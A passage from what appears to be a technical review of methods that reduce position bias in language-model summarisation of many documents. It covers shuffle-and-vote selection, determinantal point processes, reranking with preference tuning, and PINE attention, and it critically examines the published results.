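A flaw in this method may explain the result. The Multi-News summaries averaged about 215 words, so 120 of them would come to nearly 26,000 words, five times the length of the original articles. This longer text also has a beginning, a middle and an end, so asking a model to combine the summaries brings back the position bias that shuffling was supposed to remove.

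Voting avoids this, as long as the summariser chooses whole passages and does not rewrite them. Chhikara, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *LaMSUM*, used it to select representative posts from a website where people report sexual harassment. They had 545 to 867 posts from each of five cities and wanted 50 from each, so the method works in rounds:

1. Divide the posts into chunks of 100.
2. Shuffle each chunk three times, and ask the model to pick 50 posts from each version.
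3. Treat the three selections as ballots, and keep the 50 winners.
4. Pool the winners from all the chunks and start again, until only 50 posts remain.

They compared several voting rules. Plurality voting keeps the posts that appear on the most ballots. Proportional approval voting gives a ballot 1 point for its first winning post, ½ for its second and ⅓ for its third, and chooses the set with the highest total. Suppose three posts must be chosen, two ballots list posts A, B and C, and the third lists D, E and F. Plurality voting keeps A, B and C. Under the proportional rule, that set earns 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 3.67 points, while A, B and D earn 2 × (1 + ½) + 1 = 4, so the rule keeps a post from the minority ballot. Proportional approval voting gave the best results, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as the summariser.

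All four models that Chhikara and colleagues tested scored higher on ROUGE with shuffling and voting than in the same rounds without either. Three experts made the reference selections. The method also beat six older extractors in every city, although in one city its ROUGE-1 lead over the best of them was only 0.07 points.

More shuffles did not bring further gains. With chunks of 100 posts, three shuffles gave the best result in 35 of 60 comparisons, five in 12 and seven in 13. This is odd if shuffling works by evening out positions, because a post has a 30% chance (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) of never being in the first third of its chunk after three random shuffles, but only a 6% chance after seven. The benefit may therefore come mainly from voting, which discards posts that the model picks under only one order. Chhikara and colleagues measured the quality of the selections but did not plot position curves,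 so they did not test this directly.

The extra computation is moderate. For the city with 625 posts, 12 chunks need a selection across the rounds, which takes 36 requests to the model instead of 12. The method suits posts that make sense on their own, but abstractive summaries can't be voted on in the same way because two summaries rarely contain the same sentence.

### Choosing the content before writing

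An abstractive summariser can still use an order-independent method for selection if it chooses the facts first and writes afterwards. Padmakumar and colleagues did this for the ten-article news stories of DiverseSumm:

1. A language model reads each article separately and lists its key points, each one a single piece of information.
2. A determinantal point process chooses a varied subset of all the key points.
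3. The language model writes the summary from the chosen points.

A determinantal point process is a method of choosing items at random that makes similar items unlikely to appear together. It starts from a matrix of similarities between items. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that covers the set. This determinant shrinks as the items become more alike. For two items with similarity *s*, it is 1 − *s*².

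Suppose the key points are "a fire closed the mill", "a blaze shut the mill" and "the mill will reopen in March". The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the third.

| Chosen set | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Fire" and "blaze" | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 3.0% |
| "Fire" and "reopen" | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 15.6% |
| "Blaze" and "reopen" | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 15.6% |
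| All three | 0.188 | 3.0% |

The three single points and the empty set each have a determinant of 1 and share the remaining probability. A pair of points with different content is five times as likely to be selected as the pair that repeats the same content. Reordering the key points does not change any determinant, so an article's position in the input does not affect the selection. The writing step could still favour the points at the top of its list, but that list is much shorter than ten articles.

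Padmakumar and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives. One was an ordinary prompt with all ten articles, another skipped the selection and gave the model every key point, and in the third GPT-4o selected the key points. The table shows source coverage, as the percentage of questions about the articles that the summaries answered correctly:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | All key points | Points chosen by GPT-4o | Determinantal point process |
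|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | 46.2 | 54.1 | 55.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42.5 | 41.1 | 51.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.9 | 23.7 | 30.9 | 32.3 |

Condensing the articles into key points did almost nothing by itself. Most of the improvement came from having GPT-4o make the selection in a separate step, which accounted for 73% of the gain with Claude and a larger share with the other three models. The determinantal point process added at most 3.3 points.

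That advantage also depends on how the process measures similarity. Padmakumar and colleagues tried four versions of the similarity matrix, and with Claude, coverage ranged from 47.0% to 60.4%. The worst version covered less than GPT-4o's selection, and the best covered much more.

The position curves are the most direct evidence. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o covered the first articles best and Llama the last, while GPT-3.5 and Claude slightly neglected the middle. With separate selection, coverage rose for every article and became more even, most clearly for GPT-4o and Llama. Padmakumar and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers, so the size of the change is hard to state. Unlike some of the flattening in the Parliament debates and the video trials, the improvement did not come from reducing coverage of the favoured articles.

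The summaries of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama stayed about the same length, so extra length can't explain their gains. Claude had the largest gain of the four, but its summaries changed in length, which makes the gain harder to interpret.

Choosing for variety can favour trivial details and errors, which are as distinctive as important details when they appear in only one article. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores how reliable each article is. Their questions were unranked, so they could not reveal the problem with trivial details.

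Weighting the key points could help with this. To tailor a summary to a reader's request, Padmakumar and colleagues multiplied each entry of the matrix by the relevance scores of its two key points, so that relevant points were more likely to be chosen. This raised coverage of questions relevant to the request by another 1.8 to 3.7 points. The same calculation could use scores for importance or reliability instead, though they did not try this.

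For ten articles, the method takes ten requests to extract the key points and one to write the summary, plus a similarity calculation for every pair of points. With 20 points per article, that is 19,900 pairs. The selection is also random, so a second run on the same articles can produce a different summary.

### Reranking and preference tuning

Reranking chooses the best of several finished summaries without changing the prompt or the input. Ri and colleagues tried it on PoliSum, the political dataset on which extraction declined with document order. Llama-3.1 8B wrote nine summaries of each side's view, another model, Qwen2.5 14B, scored them for coverage and faithfulness, and the highest-scoring one was used.

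Ri and colleagues then used these scores for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of its own answers to make it more likely to write the better one of each pair. They repeated the cycle of writing, scoring and training ten times on 1,716 of PoliSum's inputs and kept 100 for testing.

The table gives the human annotators' average counts of key points per summary:

| Method | Key points included | Key points left out | Unsupported points added |
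|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Reranking | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Preference tuning | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Reranking raised coverage, the share of key points included, from 0.347 to 0.410. Preference tuning raised it to 0.437, though even the tuned model left out more key points than it included. Faithfulness rose from 0.642 to 0.673 with reranking and 0.724 with preference tuning. Two popular prompting methods helped less. One had three copies of the model debate their answers, and the other had the model criticise and revise its own summary.

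Ri and colleagues' main results do not break the scores down by passage position, so they don't show whether the tuned model drew more evenly on its input. It might have, because a summary that uses only the first passage should get a low coverage score. But all nine candidates come from the same model, so they probably share its bias toward early passages. The scorer also reads the passages in order and may have a position bias too. Generating the candidates from differently shuffled inputs would give the scorer more varied summaries to choose from.

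Reranking multiplies the computation needed for writing by nine and adds more for scoring. Preference tuning moves that computation into training, after which each summary takes one request. Training aimed directly at position has had modest results in summarisation. The lead-bias remedies of Grenander and colleagues and of Xing and colleagues improved news extractors by only fractions of a ROUGE point on articles whose important content comes late.

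### Attention that ignores document order

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that changes the attention calculation so that document order cannot affect the output. PINE needs no training and targets the causal mask and positional encodings, the two parts of a Transformer that make its output depend on input order.

First, PINE lets every document attend to every other document, including later ones. Within a document, each token still attends only to the tokens before it, because otherwise the model would lose the order of the words.

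PINE then replaces the documents' positions. For each document, it puts that document last and orders the others by importance, with the most important one closest. It calculates importance from attention scores without positional encodings, and divides by document length so that long documents don't automatically rank higher. If document 1 attends more to document 2 than to document 3, the order for document 1 is 3, 2, 1, whatever order the user supplied. PINE ranks the documents in the same way for each word of the answer.

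None of these steps uses the original document order. Wang and colleagues prove that if the model applies them in every layer and attention head, and for every token, the order of the documents does not affect the output. A simpler method, which hides the documents from one another and gives them all the same position, also removes the effect of order, but it did much worse when the model had to write text.

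They tested PINE on four tasks: judging which of two answers is better, answering questions from retrieved documents, designing molecules and solving mathematical problems. None was summarisation. The table shows how often two Llama-3 models picked the better of two answers to reasoning problems:

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
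| Llama-3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8.1 and 8.7 points over the random order. But a random mixture should score between the two fixed orders, and here it scores below both. Compared with the average of the fixed orders, PINE gains 0.3 points for the small model and 3.6 for the large one. With PINE, the 70-billion-parameter model's question-answering accuracy was 1.2 points above its ordinary average with ten documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. PINE's main benefit is therefore consistency, because the worst order no longer lowers the score.

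In Wang and colleagues' tests, which used unoptimised code, PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing with two documents and about eight times as long with 20. It needed hardly any extra memory. For ten documents, PINE takes far less computation than trying all 3,628,800 possible orders.

Ri and colleagues tried PINE on summaries, using it to direct Llama-3.1 8B's attention to the passages of the side it was summarising. PINE improved neither coverage nor faithfulness. The summaries included 1.21 key points on average, compared with 1.34 from the ordinary prompt, and copied longer passages from the input. Ri and colleagues had a different purpose from Wang and colleagues, and their main results contain no position curves, so the experiment does not show whether PINE makes a summary draw more evenly on its sources. It does suggest that a model can fail to cover its input for reasons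 other than document order.

Some documents also have an order that a summary should respect. A set of news reports may run from the first rumour to the official correction, and in a debate one speaker answers another. PINE discards this order, so the model would have to infer it from dates and cross-references in the text.
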